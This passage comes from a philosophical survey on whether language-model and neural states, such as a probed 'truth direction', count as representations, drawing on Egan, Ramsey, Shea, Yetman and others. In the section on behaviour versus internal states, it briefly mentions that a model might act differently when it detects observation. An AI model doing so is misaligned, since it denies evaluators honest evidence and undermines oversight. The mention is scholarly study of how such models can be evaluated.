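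Egan's main example is early vision. A mechanism takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and outputs the rate at which the intensity changes. The mathematical function it computes smooths out noise and helps the visual system find edges. As with her adding machine, stating the function compactly describes how the mechanism's states cause one another. She calls the numbers its "mathematical content" and sees little point in asking whether the mechanism *really* represents them. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi 2026) explains this using Egan's comparison with measurement. An object at 20°C has a property that we locate at 20 on a scale, but the object has no interesting relation to the number 20.

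A complete theory also covers the algorithm, the neurons that carry it out, and facts about the animal's surroundings, such as which features of a scene usually go with which internal states. Egan holds that together these explain why the animal manages to see. If a scientist adds that a certain state represents an edge, this is a gloss on the theory, not part of it.

The gloss still has uses. Scientists set out to explain how animals see edges, and the gloss connects the mathematics to that question. It also lets them classify the mechanism's runs as accurate or mistaken, though for Egan a state is accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss. In an earlier paper, Egan says that a gloss can also stand in for a theory that nobody has worked out yet. For example, the vision scientist David Marr called one structure an EDGE, which indicated the role it was going to play.

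Which gloss is best depends on what one wants to explain. A certain state in a frog's brain makes the frog flick out its tongue. This state correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. Egan would say "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how the process keeps the frog alive, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works.

An engineer who wants to catch a language model's false answers could likewise gloss the direction as "true". A researcher who wants to explain how the model acquired it from text might prefer "the sort of thing that careful writers assert". On Egan's view, the arithmetic is the same in both cases, and no further fact settles which gloss is correct. Both glosses may also be placeholders, since a researcher can find the direction with a probe long before anyone knows how the model computes it.

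Orlandi is not persuaded by the frog example. A state may represent something, independently of our interests, even if we can't say exactly what. Some contents are more plausible than others because of how the mechanism works and the environment it works in. Orlandi also thinks that Egan begs the question when she says the same kind of state could have had another content. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tire gauge, depending on what it measures and where. Even if the visual and auditory systems computed the same function, their states might not be of the same kind.

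Other critics attack Egan's realism about the vehicles. *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* argues that her mathematical descriptions are idealizations too, because they assume an infinite precision that noisy neurons don't have. If idealization counts against the reality of content, it should also count against the reality of the vehicles. This is less of a problem for language models, because researchers know exactly what arithmetic the models perform. But a direction can still be a simplification. Bürger and colleagues, whose work Friedman and Duede discuss, concluded that models track truth with two directions, one of which is sensitive to whether a statement is affirmative or negated. So even a deflationist has to check that the vehicle is what the researcher thinks it is.

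### Richmond on what the word "representation" does

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond asks what the concept of representation lets scientists do, rather than what representation is. He answers that it lets them use the structure of one thing as a model of another. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated the positions of heavenly bodies, contains a pin that slides in a slot. When scholars say that the pin and slot represent the moon's uneven motion, they turn a fact about the moon into a hypothesis about how the gears turn.

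Neuroscientists do the same with the brain. If a mouse reliably finds the shortest way home, the relation between the paths it has taken and that route is a good rough model of what its brain does, and a method for calculating the route is a candidate model of the steps in between. Richmond describes this as using the environment to model the brain, the reverse of the usual slogan that the brain models the environment. "Misrepresentation" is then a label for cases that depart from the model, which scientists may ignore or study, depending on how much they can learn from them.

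Richmond calls his account realist. Anyone can project the structure of the environment onto a brain, but the explanation succeeds only if the brain's causal structure matches it. He doesn't deny that some brain states have a special property of representing, but he holds that we can understand how the explanations work without knowing what this property is.

The research on the truth direction fits this account well. Researchers who say that a direction represents truth are using the logic of truth as a model of the network. Negating a true statement makes it false, so if the model is right, adding "not" should move the projection to the other side. The early probe failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated statements, and researchers learned something about the network from the failure without first having to decide what representation is. But Richmond does not answer whether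 the direction *really* represents truth, because he thinks the explanations don't depend on the answer.

### Ramsey's job description challenge

William Ramsey denies that many of the states scientists call representations really are representations. In the mid-1980s, he was a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, where researchers were developing neural network models of the mind. He kept asking how the units inside a network functioned as representations, and often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?"

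In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) poses what he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who says that a state is a representation must explain what it does in the system that makes it function as one. A theory of content doesn't meet this challenge, because it explains why a representation is about cats and not dogs but assumes that the state is a representation.

Ramsey thinks that symbols in classical programs qualify as genuine representations. Suppose a robot plans a route on its stored map. To explain why the route also works in the building, we have to mention that the symbols on the map stand for rooms and doors.

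Ramsey thinks that what he calls receptors are not representations. A receptor is a state that responds reliably to some condition, as certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. Responding reliably can't be enough, since smoke responds reliably to fire without representing it. The philosopher Fred Dretske added the requirement that the state be part of the system *because* it responds to the condition. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, explains Ramsey's counterexample. A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger, and the gunsmith put it there for that reason, so it meets Dretske's requirement, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. We can explain everything the pin does by saying the trigger moves it and it sets off the round. Adding that the pin means "someone has pulled the trigger" would explain nothing more.

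Ramsey concludes that many of the states that neuroscientists and neural network researchers call representations are only relays. The researchers' theories may still be correct without the word "representation", and he leaves open whether brains use representations at all. His eliminativism is therefore partial and depends on what each kind of state turns out to do.

On this view, the evidence does not yet show that the truth direction represents truth. The direction responds to true statements and affects the output, but a firing pin also responds to the trigger and sets off the cartridge without representing anything. Showing that training strengthened the direction because it responds to truth would not help, since a gunsmith also includes the pin because it responds to the trigger.

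Sprevak accepts the point about the firing pin but rejects the conclusion about neural networks. Ramsey counts a symbol as a representation when it belongs to an internal model that stands in for the world while the system reasons. Sprevak sees no reason why a receptor can't belong to such a model. Neuroscientists treat the activity of edge detectors as part of an animal's wider model of its surroundings, and use it to explain why the animal's inferences about those surroundings succeed. So a state that is only a relay when considered alone may have a representational role in the larger system.

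Researchers can look for this in a language model. Suppose the model is asked whether two statements are both true. If later layers combine the projections for the two statements to get the answer, the projections stand in for the statements' truth, and it is hard to explain why the answer is right without mentioning this. If a projection only makes the word "true" more likely to come next, "relay" may describe it well enough. Several realists have since proposed exact criteria for meeting Ramsey's challenge.

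### Why nobody says that a firing pin represents

Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, starts from the fact that scientists say that cells in a frog's brain represent flies, but never that firing pins represent triggers. Ramsey's argument would lead us to expect them to make this mistake about firing pins. Akagi's explanation is that scientists ascribe representations only to systems that they construe as organisms. To construe something as an organism is to see it as having goals and behavior, and to believe that its internal mechanisms produce the behavior and that the behavior promotes the goals. A state of the system then represents a condition if the condition reliably causes the state and the state is a working part of one of these mechanisms.

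A frog qualifies easily, and its goals help settle the content. A fly and a wiggling pellet set off the same cells, but only the fly matters to the frog as food, so scientists say the cells represent "fly" and not "fly or pellet". A gun doesn't qualify, because people don't normally see it as having goals of its own. The robot Herbert, which wandered around a laboratory at MIT collecting soda cans, is a borderline case. People can see Herbert as pursuing cans, and the more seriously they take this, the more willing they are to say that its states represent cans.

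Language models look like borderline cases of the same kind. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as trying to answer questions correctly will naturally say that one of its directions represents truth, while someone who thinks of the same network as a formula for predicting text may see only a correlation. Akagi can explain why they disagree even if neither is mistaken about the network. But, as Akagi acknowledges, this is more an account of the people who ascribe representations than of the states themselves. If the two people agree on everything the direction does, Akagi's criteria provide no further fact about the network that would settle the dispute.

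### Homunculi under another name

Guest and Martin's *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?* takes its title from Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake can't list a cake as an ingredient, not even a small one. They accuse neuroscientists of making this mistake in their explanations. Many researchers explain how rats and people find their way by saying that the brain contains a "cognitive map". But reading a map is one of the abilities that a theory of navigation should explain, so the explanation reintroduces a homunculus to read the map. Guest and Martin also think that the map adds nothing to the theory, because "cognitive map" is sometimes just another name for the ability to navigate, and sometimes for the hippocampus, the part of the brain where researchers look for the map.

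Guest and Martin reject Dennett's argument that no homunculi remain in a theory if it runs as a computer program. Buying a cake from a confectioner doesn't teach you how to make one. Likewise, a program can produce the right output because people have put the results of their own thinking into it. Guest and Martin mention human-labeled data and training on human feedback, both common in AI.

The confectioner example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a working program is automatically an explanation, but it doesn't show that the program contains an unexplained reader. The chess program works without one, and Guest and Martin would need to show that cognitive maps are different. They do argue that nobody has yet found the mechanisms that would connect a map to the environment and plan a route with it, but this is an empirical claim that later research could overturn.

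They don't object to vehicles either. They adopt Egan's distinction, treat content as a gloss that may help with teaching, and want theories to concentrate on what the vehicles do. Their warning applies to the truth direction in two ways. First, people decided which training sentences to label "true", so the probe's success partly reflects what those people knew. Second, "the model knows this is false because it represents falsehood" explains very little without an account of how later layers use the state. The interventions partly answer this by showing that later layers do use it.

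### Behavior or internal states

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein think language models are in one respect easier to study than people. We have less evidence from the models' behavior, but "we have perfect internal access" to them. Friedman and Duede doubt that we can use this access to find out whether a model has beliefs.

Researchers commonly look for beliefs in an AI system by finding a candidate state, such as a position along the truth direction, and checking it against a list of features that beliefs have. Herrmann and Levinstein's list says the states should be mostly true, fit together, occur across many subjects and guide the system's output. Friedman and Duede object that a state could pass without being a belief. A person can *accept* a claim, or treat it as good enough to act on, without believing it. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that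 a client is innocent. Acceptances also guide action, fit together and occur across many subjects.

Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to the next, while acceptances shift with the practical stakes. To find out which one somebody has, we vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the person does. A probe that sorts sentences into true and false can't make this distinction, and Friedman and Duede say that designing a dataset that could would be a research project in itself.

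Friedman and Duede would therefore begin with a model's behavior in many settings, varying the prompts, the tools it can use and what it has already read. One of their examples is an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked a model, for instance, whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then had it choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the model debated the issue or read about it, its stated opinions shifted significantly and its choices shifted too. Friedman and Duede note that one can report this result without claiming that the model believes anything.

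Behavior can also show researchers what to look for inside. Some weakly electric fish change their electric fields when they meet, to avoid jamming each other's signals. Scientists had mapped this response by applying signals to the fish's whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realized that whole-body signals come mainly from other fish, while prey affect only a small area. They then applied signals to small areas and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

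Friedman and Duede don't dismiss research on internal states, but they think it can't be the largest part of the explanation. They also think many practical questions about trust and safety can be answered without deciding whether models have beliefs.

Realists can accept most of this and still reply that two systems may behave alike but work differently. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in people's behavior corresponds to a pattern of structures in the brain. The bar-code images have this kind of correspondence, because the program prints perfect bars and then adds noise. Dennett responds with a second set of images, which he made almost the other way around. The program scatters black dots around five positions along each row, producing five blurry bands. It then repeatedly picks narrow strips of three dots at random and gives all the dots in a strip the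 color of the majority. The resulting image has fairly sharp bars, although no step in the program draws a bar. Dennett suspects that beliefs seem definite for a similar reason, because people have to fit a much messier state into words.

Dennett admits that one can tell the two kinds of image apart. In the first kind, the bars almost always end exactly at every tenth dot, while in the second they are more often a dot too long or too short. He thinks it can be rational to ignore this difference and call both "bar code". That is reasonable for someone who wants a short description, but less so for someone who needs to know where the description will fail, because the errors depend on the process that produced the image.

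Two language models could give identical answers in every test so far, even though an internal direction tracks what is true in one model and what the questioner is likely to accept in the other. Their answers will differ when someone with a false belief asks about it. Friedman and Duede would recommend testing that situation, and the test would distinguish the models if anybody thought of it. But they also mention that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and then further tests of the same kind might not help. A realist would check whether the direction changes with the facts or with the questioner's opinion, and then alter it to see how the answers change.

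## The view that representation is a fact about the system itself

Realists think some internal states represent things regardless of what an observer wants to explain. Their main argument is that these states explain why some systems succeed in many different conditions. Yetman borrows an example from Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). A squirrel can get to a bird feeder from many starting points and past many obstacles. An explanation in terms of its nerves and muscles would be different for each trip. If the squirrel has one inner state that stands in for the feeder's location and another that stands in for its goal, a single explanation covers all the trips, including ones it has never made.

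Shea accepts that the physical account leaves out no causes. One can always describe how the surroundings affect a system's inputs, how the inputs change its internal states until it moves, and how the movement affects the surroundings. For some systems, there is nothing to add. Shea agrees with Ramsey, for example, that calling a gun's firing pin a representation only repeats the causal account in other words. The same is true of certain bacteria, which contain a tiny magnet that aligns them with the earth's magnetic field, so they swim along it.

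Shea therefore has to say how the squirrel differs from the bacterium. He wants a theory on which content explains behavior *better* than the causal chain does, but he doesn't require content to be indispensable. He defines content by properties that a system would have even if nobody tried to explain its behavior, so content doesn't depend on an interpreter.

### Shea's theory step by step

Shea starts from what a system achieves. He calls an outcome a *task function* if the system produces it robustly and the right kind of history explains why. "Robustly" means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. For example, people correct their arm's movement while reaching for something, and they learn to reach differently if they put on prism goggles. The history is of the right kind if the system produces the outcome partly because of what the outcome led to before.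 This can happen through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or because the outcome has helped keep the organism alive. All three apply when a mountain chickadee retrieves food, but a river that carries a spider downstream has no task function. For an artifact, a designer's intentions can replace the history.

Training a language model looks like a case of learning from feedback. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" does so partly because training kept the changes to its weights that improved such predictions. The model also chooses the right verb form for many other subjects, so doing this is plausibly one of its task functions.

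The system also needs internal states that relate to its surroundings in a way it can exploit. One such relation is correlation. For example, a state may tend to occur when part of a surface is red. The other is structural correspondence, in which relations among several states mirror relations among several things, as on a map.

Lastly, the system has to process these states in a way that suits the relation. Suppose somebody trains a system to detect which way a surface is moving and to move in the same direction. It could register the color and motion of many small patches separately, use these to work out which patches belong to the same surface, and then find the surface's overall direction. Shea calls this sequence of steps the system's *algorithm*. A system with a stored answer for every possible scene would behave identically, but it would have no internal states for the patches. Which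 algorithm a system uses is a fact about its physical processes, because each step has to correspond to a change inside it. The processes in brains and trained networks may not divide up as neatly as in this example.

On this view, a state represents a condition if its relation to that condition explains, given how the system processes the state, how the system performs its task function. The processing doesn't have to be sensitive to content, and nothing inside the system has to interpret the state. For example, Moniac, a computer that models the British economy, uses the water levels in its tanks to represent quantities such as national income and tax. The water moves only because of its physical properties and the shape of the machine, but the machine's design makes the levels change as the corresponding sums of money would.

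If Shea is right that the vehicles are real, we should expect a system that registers a green patch as red to make further mistakes in whatever it infers from the patch's color. Shea also thinks real vehicles explain why a system's set of representations tends to be stable and to change piece by piece. An interpretivist can accept such patterns after seeing them, but has less reason to predict them from behavior alone.

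Egan could accept most of these ingredients, since her own theory of vision has similar ones. She would still call the content a gloss, while Shea thinks that the ingredients, when they come together in a system, give its states content. This disagreement is partly about how to use the word "content". But Egan also thinks the choice between "fly" and "food" depends on the explainer's purpose, whereas Shea thinks it depends on the task function, which doesn't change with the explainer.

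### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman offers a checklist that researchers can apply to language models. A state R of a system S represents a property z if

1. *Information:* R carries information about z, so that I(R;z) > 0.
2. *Exploitability:* S is able to use this information.
3. *Behavior:* using it enables S to behave robustly with respect to z.
4. *Role:* R is a working part of the mechanism that produces this behavior.

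The table applies the conditions to a driver's map of Toronto and to the state for grammatical number that Millière and Buckner discuss. The map is outside the driver, so it is only an analogy.

| Condition | Map of Toronto | State for grammatical number |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The lines on the map match the streets. | A probe can tell from the activations whether the subject is plural. |
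| Exploitability | The driver can choose turns by looking at the lines. | A simple probe can read the number, so later layers probably can too. |
| Behavior | The driver can get from any part of the city to any other. | The model can choose the right verb form for many different subjects. |
| Role | The lines affect which turns the driver takes. | When researchers erase the number, the model makes agreement errors. |

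Yetman compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt, and the network to an adult. If the child can follow the clues, the adult surely can. But the adult may also manage clues that are too hard for the child, so a simple probe's failure is poor evidence that the network can't use the information.

The third condition requires behavior to be robust, but it doesn't require success. A driver who always reads the map upside down will repeatedly fail to arrive, but Yetman thinks it would be absurd to say the driver has no map. Shea ties representation more closely to success and failure, which matters in the dispute over misrepresentation.

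The role condition excludes information that is present but that the system does not use. Baker and colleagues give the example of an image network trained only to name the category of an object. A linear probe can read the object's pose from the network's middle layers, though not from its input or output layers, so the middle layers carry the information in a form that the network could use. But if researchers change the pose information and the network still names the same categories, they have no evidence that the information plays a role. A state can also play a role in one kind of behavior but not another. If erasing what looked like information about parts of speech made a model worse only at telling dogs from horses, Yetman would not say that the state represents parts of speech when the model forms sentences.

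Yetman presents the four conditions as jointly sufficient, but Ramsey's firing pin seems to meet them. The pin's position carries information about the trigger, and the gun's mechanism can use this information. The gun fires when someone pulls the trigger, in heat or cold and at any angle, and the pin is part of the mechanism that makes it fire. Yetman counts any organized physical entity as a system, which weakens the reply that a gun doesn't behave. Yetman may therefore need to add Shea's requirement that content explain something the causal chain does not.

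### States whose relations mirror relations among things

Many realists have hoped that structural correspondence would separate real representations from relays such as the firing pin. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, states Shea's definition. Let V be a relation among vehicles v₁, v₂ and so on, and let H be a relation among things in the world. There is a structural correspondence if some function f assigns a thing to each vehicle so that, for every pair,

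V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

On an ordinary map, the vehicles are dots, f assigns a city to each dot, V is the relation "above" and H is the relation "north of". The dot for Oslo is above the dot for Rome, and Oslo is north of Rome.

The standard biological example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains place cells that each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular area. Cells that stand for nearby places tend to activate each other, so co-activation corresponds to nearness, though neighboring cells don't generally stand for neighboring places. Before a rat sets off, the cells sometimes fire in the order in which it will pass the places. Shea supposes that rats choose short routes by picking the shortest of these sequences. If so, co-activation among the cells helps the rat find its way.

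Correspondences between a system's states and things in the world are easy to find, so for one to count as a representation, the system also has to use it. In a test Artiga describes, the system should do better at its task if we make the relations among its states more closely match the relations among the things they correspond to, and worse if we make the match less close. The visual cortex might fail this test. Cells that are close together respond to points that are close together in the visual field, but this arrangement may exist only because short connections save energy. In that case, an animal would see just as well if someone moved the cells and kept all their connections.

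The same test applies to artificial networks. Suppose a researcher finds that a language model's states for cities have the same arrangement as the cities on a globe. The model might use the distances between the states to estimate distances between cities, or it might only use each state separately. To find out which, the researcher would have to distort the arrangement while leaving each state's link to its own city intact.

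### Plants with structural representations

Morgan (2013) argues in *Representations gone mental* that structural representations are no different from the receptors that Ramsey rejects. Fruit flies have neurons whose activity varies with temperature, which helps them avoid heat. The relations among the levels of activity mirror the relations among the temperatures, so these receptors have a structural correspondence with what they detect. Even a receptor with only two states has a very simple correspondence of this kind. Morgan says the oil light in a car is just as much a measuring instrument as the fuel gauge, although it makes fewer distinctions.

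If receptors count as representations, so do the circadian clocks of plants. A circadian clock, which most organisms have, is a chemical process with a cycle of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the earth's rotation. Its phases match the phases of the day, and plants use this to time what they do. The concept still excludes the "clock" of a Somalian cavefish that evolved in darkness, because that clock's 47-hour cycle matches nothing outside the fish.

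Some plants can meet even a stricter requirement, that real representations also work *offline*, when the system has no current contact with what they stand for. *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves overnight toward where the sun will rise, and can keep doing this for several days without sunlight.

Morgan concludes that structural representation, even offline, can't be what makes a state *mental* in the sense that memories and plans are, but doesn't conclude that plants have no representations. Someone who only wants to know whether a language model has representations can accept this. But anyone who takes a structural correspondence in a model as a sign of thought would have to explain why the plant isn't thinking.

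### Artiga's dilemma

Artiga thinks Morgan's argument relies on a very loose reading of "use". Take a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when a bat's ultrasound is present and off otherwise, and suppose it fires 50 times as fast when on. If an experimenter raised this to 100 times, and "on" still meant that a bat was near, the cricket would escape just as often. It uses the two states and makes no use of the relation between them. Artiga sets out stricter readings, each of which keeps the requirements of the one before:

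| What the reading requires | Example that qualifies |
|---|---|
| The system uses states that have a structural correspondence. | The cricket's bat detector |
| It also uses the relation among the states. | A bee that has learned to associate yellow with nectar |
| Some part of it responds to this relation. | Neurons that detect when other neurons fire together, which may be how the brain registers that one object is both yellow and round |
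| It performs several mathematical operations on the states. | An insect that finds food by comparing a stored view with its present one |
| It can do this offline. | The rat's place cells before a run |

Artiga argues that no reading of "structural representation" gives realists what they want. Loose readings include simple detectors, or pairs of connected detectors like the bee's. Strict readings exclude these, but then the added requirements, rather than the structural correspondence, seem to make a state a representation. For example, a state that lets an animal plan a route through a place it can't currently perceive looks like a representation because the place is absent, and the correspondence may matter little. The added requirements also don't reliably occur together (circadian clocks are simple but run offline), so "structural representation" may not name a single natural kind.

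Artiga objects to the claim that using a structural correspondence is what makes something a clear case of representation, but doesn't deny that such correspondences help explain why systems succeed. The objection weakens Shea's theory as a whole less, because in that theory plain correlation can also give a state content, and the task function matters whether the content comes from correlation or structural correspondence.

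### States that direct behavior

The examples so far concern states that describe how things are. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) considers states that shape what a system does, such as intentions and motor commands, and asks which of them meet Ramsey's challenge to explain what makes a state function as a representation.

Ward answers that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviors. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex might lead it to grasp an object with different fingers depending on the object's shape, or from different starting positions. Saying that the state represents *grasping* then helps, because grasping is what the movements have in common. By contrast, a motor neuron in the spinal cord can make a muscle contract in only one way, by releasing a chemical where it meets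 the muscle. Ward calls such a state a trigger and thinks a simple causal explanation is enough. The heart is also a trigger, since it can distribute oxygen only by pumping blood.

The state only has to be *able* to work through different behaviors. A monkey that always grasps the same way could still have the representation, if an injured finger would lead it to grasp differently. Ward also requires the state to make a specific contribution, so that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. Parts of the brain that keep a person balanced help them throw a ball but don't represent throwing.

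On this account, a state in a language model that could only make the word "sorry" more likely would be a trigger. If a state led the model to decline requests in whatever words and language suited the conversation, it would be a much better candidate for a representation of declining.

Ward admits that the account depends on how finely we divide up behaviors. If beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute count as different behaviors, then a heart has several ways to distribute oxygen and is no longer a mere trigger. One reply is that the context of explanation determines which differences count. But then a state represents only relative to a context, which moves the account toward Egan's view. The other reply is that two behaviors differ only if the part of the system that receives the state treats them differently. This suits a realist better, but Ward thinks it may be circular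 or may only move the problem elsewhere.

### Whether language models only look up stored patterns

A language model might not need representations if it could produce all its outputs by retrieving stored answers. Yetman calls the idea that models work this way the look-up table view, and finds versions of it in several well-known criticisms of language models. A look-up table pairs each input with an output, so it can't handle inputs it doesn't list. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12.

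Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that no system could behave intelligently by storing a response to every possible input, because there are too many inputs. A black-and-white photograph of his cat has 1,542,984 pixels with 256 possible shades each, so there are 256^1,542,984 possible images of that size. Text has the same problem, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴ sequences of just 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones for a model to store a reply to each. Poldrack concludes that an intelligent system must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world.

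The numbers rule out a complete table, but they don't show that whatever replaces it consists of representations. The image networks that Poldrack discusses apply the same operation to every part of an image, which works well because a cat on the left looks like a cat on the right. A network can benefit from this fact without having any state that stands in for it.

Good performance doesn't show that a system uses representations. In Yetman's example, Maha is driving home by a familiar route when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school, which she has never done from there. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every street, or had a habit of turning right that happened to work. Language models can also get correct answers through habits like this. BERT tended to classify a sentence as following from another whenever it used only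 words from that other sentence. By this rule, "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". The rule gives correct answers on many common test questions but fails on questions designed to expose it.

In 2022, Patel and Pavlick tested more directly for stored pairs, using a much weaker model than those in use today. They gave this GPT model 60 color codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colors from another part. Each code gives the amounts of red, green and blue, so orange is [255, 165, 0]. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time. This may understate the model's ability, since "wine" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red".

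The model's training data could have included many ordinary color codes from the internet, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole color space. This gave every name a new code but kept the colors' positions relative to each other. One such rotation moves each number one place to the right, so orange becomes [0, 255, 165] and red changes from [255, 0, 0] to [0, 255, 0]. The distance between them remains 165. The model got 36% right with the rotated codes, compared with 13% when the experimenters paired codes and names at random, which destroyed the relative positions.

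A table of memorized pairs can't explain why rotation didn't hurt performance. Yetman thinks the natural explanation is that the model had learned the structure of color space. The result resembles what Artiga's test requires, since performance fell when the relations no longer matched. But the experimenters changed the examples in the prompt rather than the model's internal states, so they did not show which states, if any, have this structure. For evidence about that, Yetman turns to experiments on the internal states of networks, such as one trained on the board game Othello.

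### Approximate retrieval and compression

Defenders of the look-up view can say that models retrieve answers approximately. Yetman describes a toy translator from English to French that sorts words by their pairs of letters. It has stored "chaton" as the translation of "kitten", which contains the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt". Given the new word "kitty", it matches these pairs and answers "chaton". Yetman replies that approximate retrieval still involves representation, because the translator compares the new word with stored representations of letter pairs.

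The reply works, but it supports realism less than it may seem to, because the translator's states are about spelling, not cats. A critic who says that a model only matches surface patterns can agree that the model represents those patterns.

Ted Chiang has compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, which suggests that models compress text and only appear to go beyond it. Prediction and compression are closely related. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to record that token. A token with a probability of ½ takes 1 bit, while one with a probability of 1 in 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so better predictions produce shorter files. Yetman argues that compression may be how models come to have representations. A file full of multiplications is shorter if it contains a method for multiplying instead of every answer. Still, a JPEG compresses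 a picture of a cat without any state that stands in for the cat, so knowing that a model compresses text isn't enough to determine what it represents.

Later research suggests that models both memorize and generalize. Yetman cites Kiyomaru and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that memorization is more common in larger models and for text that occurs often in the training data. In 2025, Menta and colleagues traced memorization mainly to attention in the later layers, while earlier layers mattered more for generalization. Misra and Mahowald found evidence in 2024 that models learn abstract grammatical rules that extend to rare constructions. A model might therefore reproduce a famous poem it has memorized, but use a representation of grammatical number to choose a verb in a sentence that wasn't in its training data. Yetman claims only that language models don't *always* work like look-up tables,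 and doesn't offer a general account of when they use representations.

### Which property, and which conditions

Yetman's conditions can show that a state represents something without showing what. The state for grammatical number might stand for a plural subject, the verb form that should come next, or the presence of more than one object. These usually occur together, so neither a probe nor an erasure can easily distinguish them, but unusual sentences can. "The scissors" is grammatically plural but can refer to one object, and "the keys opened the door" has a plural subject whose verb would be the same in the singular. Shea's theory may narrow the choice further. If the task function is to choose the right verb form, the number of objects in the world is a poor candidate, because a model that tracked it would choose the wrong verb form for "scissors".

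Neither philosopher claims that the conditions are necessary. Yetman takes no position on this and doubts that anyone can give a complete definition of representation. Shea expects different sufficient conditions to apply to different kinds of system, and leaves conscious thoughts and ordinary beliefs for a later theory. A state that fails the conditions might therefore still represent something in another way. For instance, a person can think about unicorns, even though no brain state could carry information about whether a unicorn is nearby, because unicorns don't exist.

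## Whether named modules correspond to real parts

Shea and Yetman both require a representation to play a working role inside the system. Researchers who attribute content to a part therefore need to know whether the part exists, and a name like "evaluator" can make its existence seem established when it isn't.

People use a module's name in three ways. A programmer may write EVALUATE above a routine as a reminder of its purpose, which is useful even if a bug stops the routine from evaluating anything. A player may say that a program has a strong defense to summarize how the whole program behaves, without supposing that some part of it is the defense. Someone may also use a name to claim that a separable part of the system does the named job.

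Only the claim about a part concerns how the system is built, and it needs more support than the other two. Researchers must be able to locate the vehicle, although it may be spread over many places. Changing the part alone must change what the system does, and damaging it should impair the named job much more than other jobs. A chart of subsystems can meet all the conditions on a good decomposition and still fail these tests if the machine works in some other way.

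The evaluator in the simple chess program passes the selective damage test. If someone makes it return random numbers, the program still produces legal moves and looks at every reply, but it gives its queen away. The computer's power supply fails the test, because cutting the power stops everything. The test is not perfect, however. If the program had a backup copy of the evaluator, disabling one copy would not change how the program plays, although both would be real evaluators.

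### Wishful names in symbolic programs

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were fooling themselves with names in their programs that he called "wishful mnemonics". In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a short review with the same title as McDermott's paper, Paine (2009) explains that these names describe what programmers would like a program to do instead of what it does. McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

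*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's main example, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott says this researcher is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding.

Suppose the loop looks for keywords in a question and prints whichever stored answer shares the most keywords with it. Once it is renamed G0034, it is plainly a keyword matcher. But if the chess program's evaluator were renamed G0035, a stranger could still work out that it evaluates positions, because it counts 9 for each queen and 5 for each rook, and its result decides between moves. So McDermott's test removes only the support that a claim gets from a psychological name, and some claims have other support.

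Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. Researchers have called collections of questions "reading comprehension" datasets, and when programs outscored people on them, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the programs could sometimes score well through statistical shortcuts that had little to do with comprehension. Mitchell accepts the reply that such words are only shorthand, but thinks the shorthand can still mislead the public and even affect how experts think.

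In a learned network, nobody names the units before training, so every neuron starts out as something like "layer 28, neuron 2760", which is as meaningless as G0034. Wishful names can only come afterward, when a researcher looks at what activates a unit and labels it.

### A true description with no part behind it

In *Brainstorms*, Dennett gives an example of a psychological description that is true of a chess program but corresponds to none of its parts. The designer of one program said that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing stored in the rival program meant "I should get my queen out early".

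Such a habit could arise from an evaluator that adds a small bonus for every square a piece can move to. Suppose both sides open by moving the pawn in front of the king forward two squares. White's queen can now move to 4 squares, but if it moves diagonally to the edge of the board, it can then move to 13. Moving the king's-side knight to its usual square raises the knight's count only from 3 to 5. The program will often choose the queen move, although its designer never thought about when queens should come out.

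The description of the program is a good summary, but it would be a mistake to look for the part that holds the belief. A programmer could stop the habit by removing the bonus, and this would also change where the program puts its knights, bishops and rooks.

Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, adds that a system can conform to a rule for good reason without containing the rule. Planets conform to laws of motion, but nothing selected them for doing so. At the other extreme, a program looks up a rule and applies it. Between these extremes, selection or learning can shape a system to conform to a rule it does not store, as evolution shaped birds' wings to conform to principles of aerodynamics.

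A language model may be in this middle position too. The experiments on agreement suggest that it has a state that represents whether the subject is plural. But the model need not have another state that represents the rule that verbs agree with their subjects. That rule may exist only in how the weights make the choice of verb depend on the first state. A realist about the state for number can therefore accept that many true statements about the model don't describe any particular part of it.

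### The "dog" node

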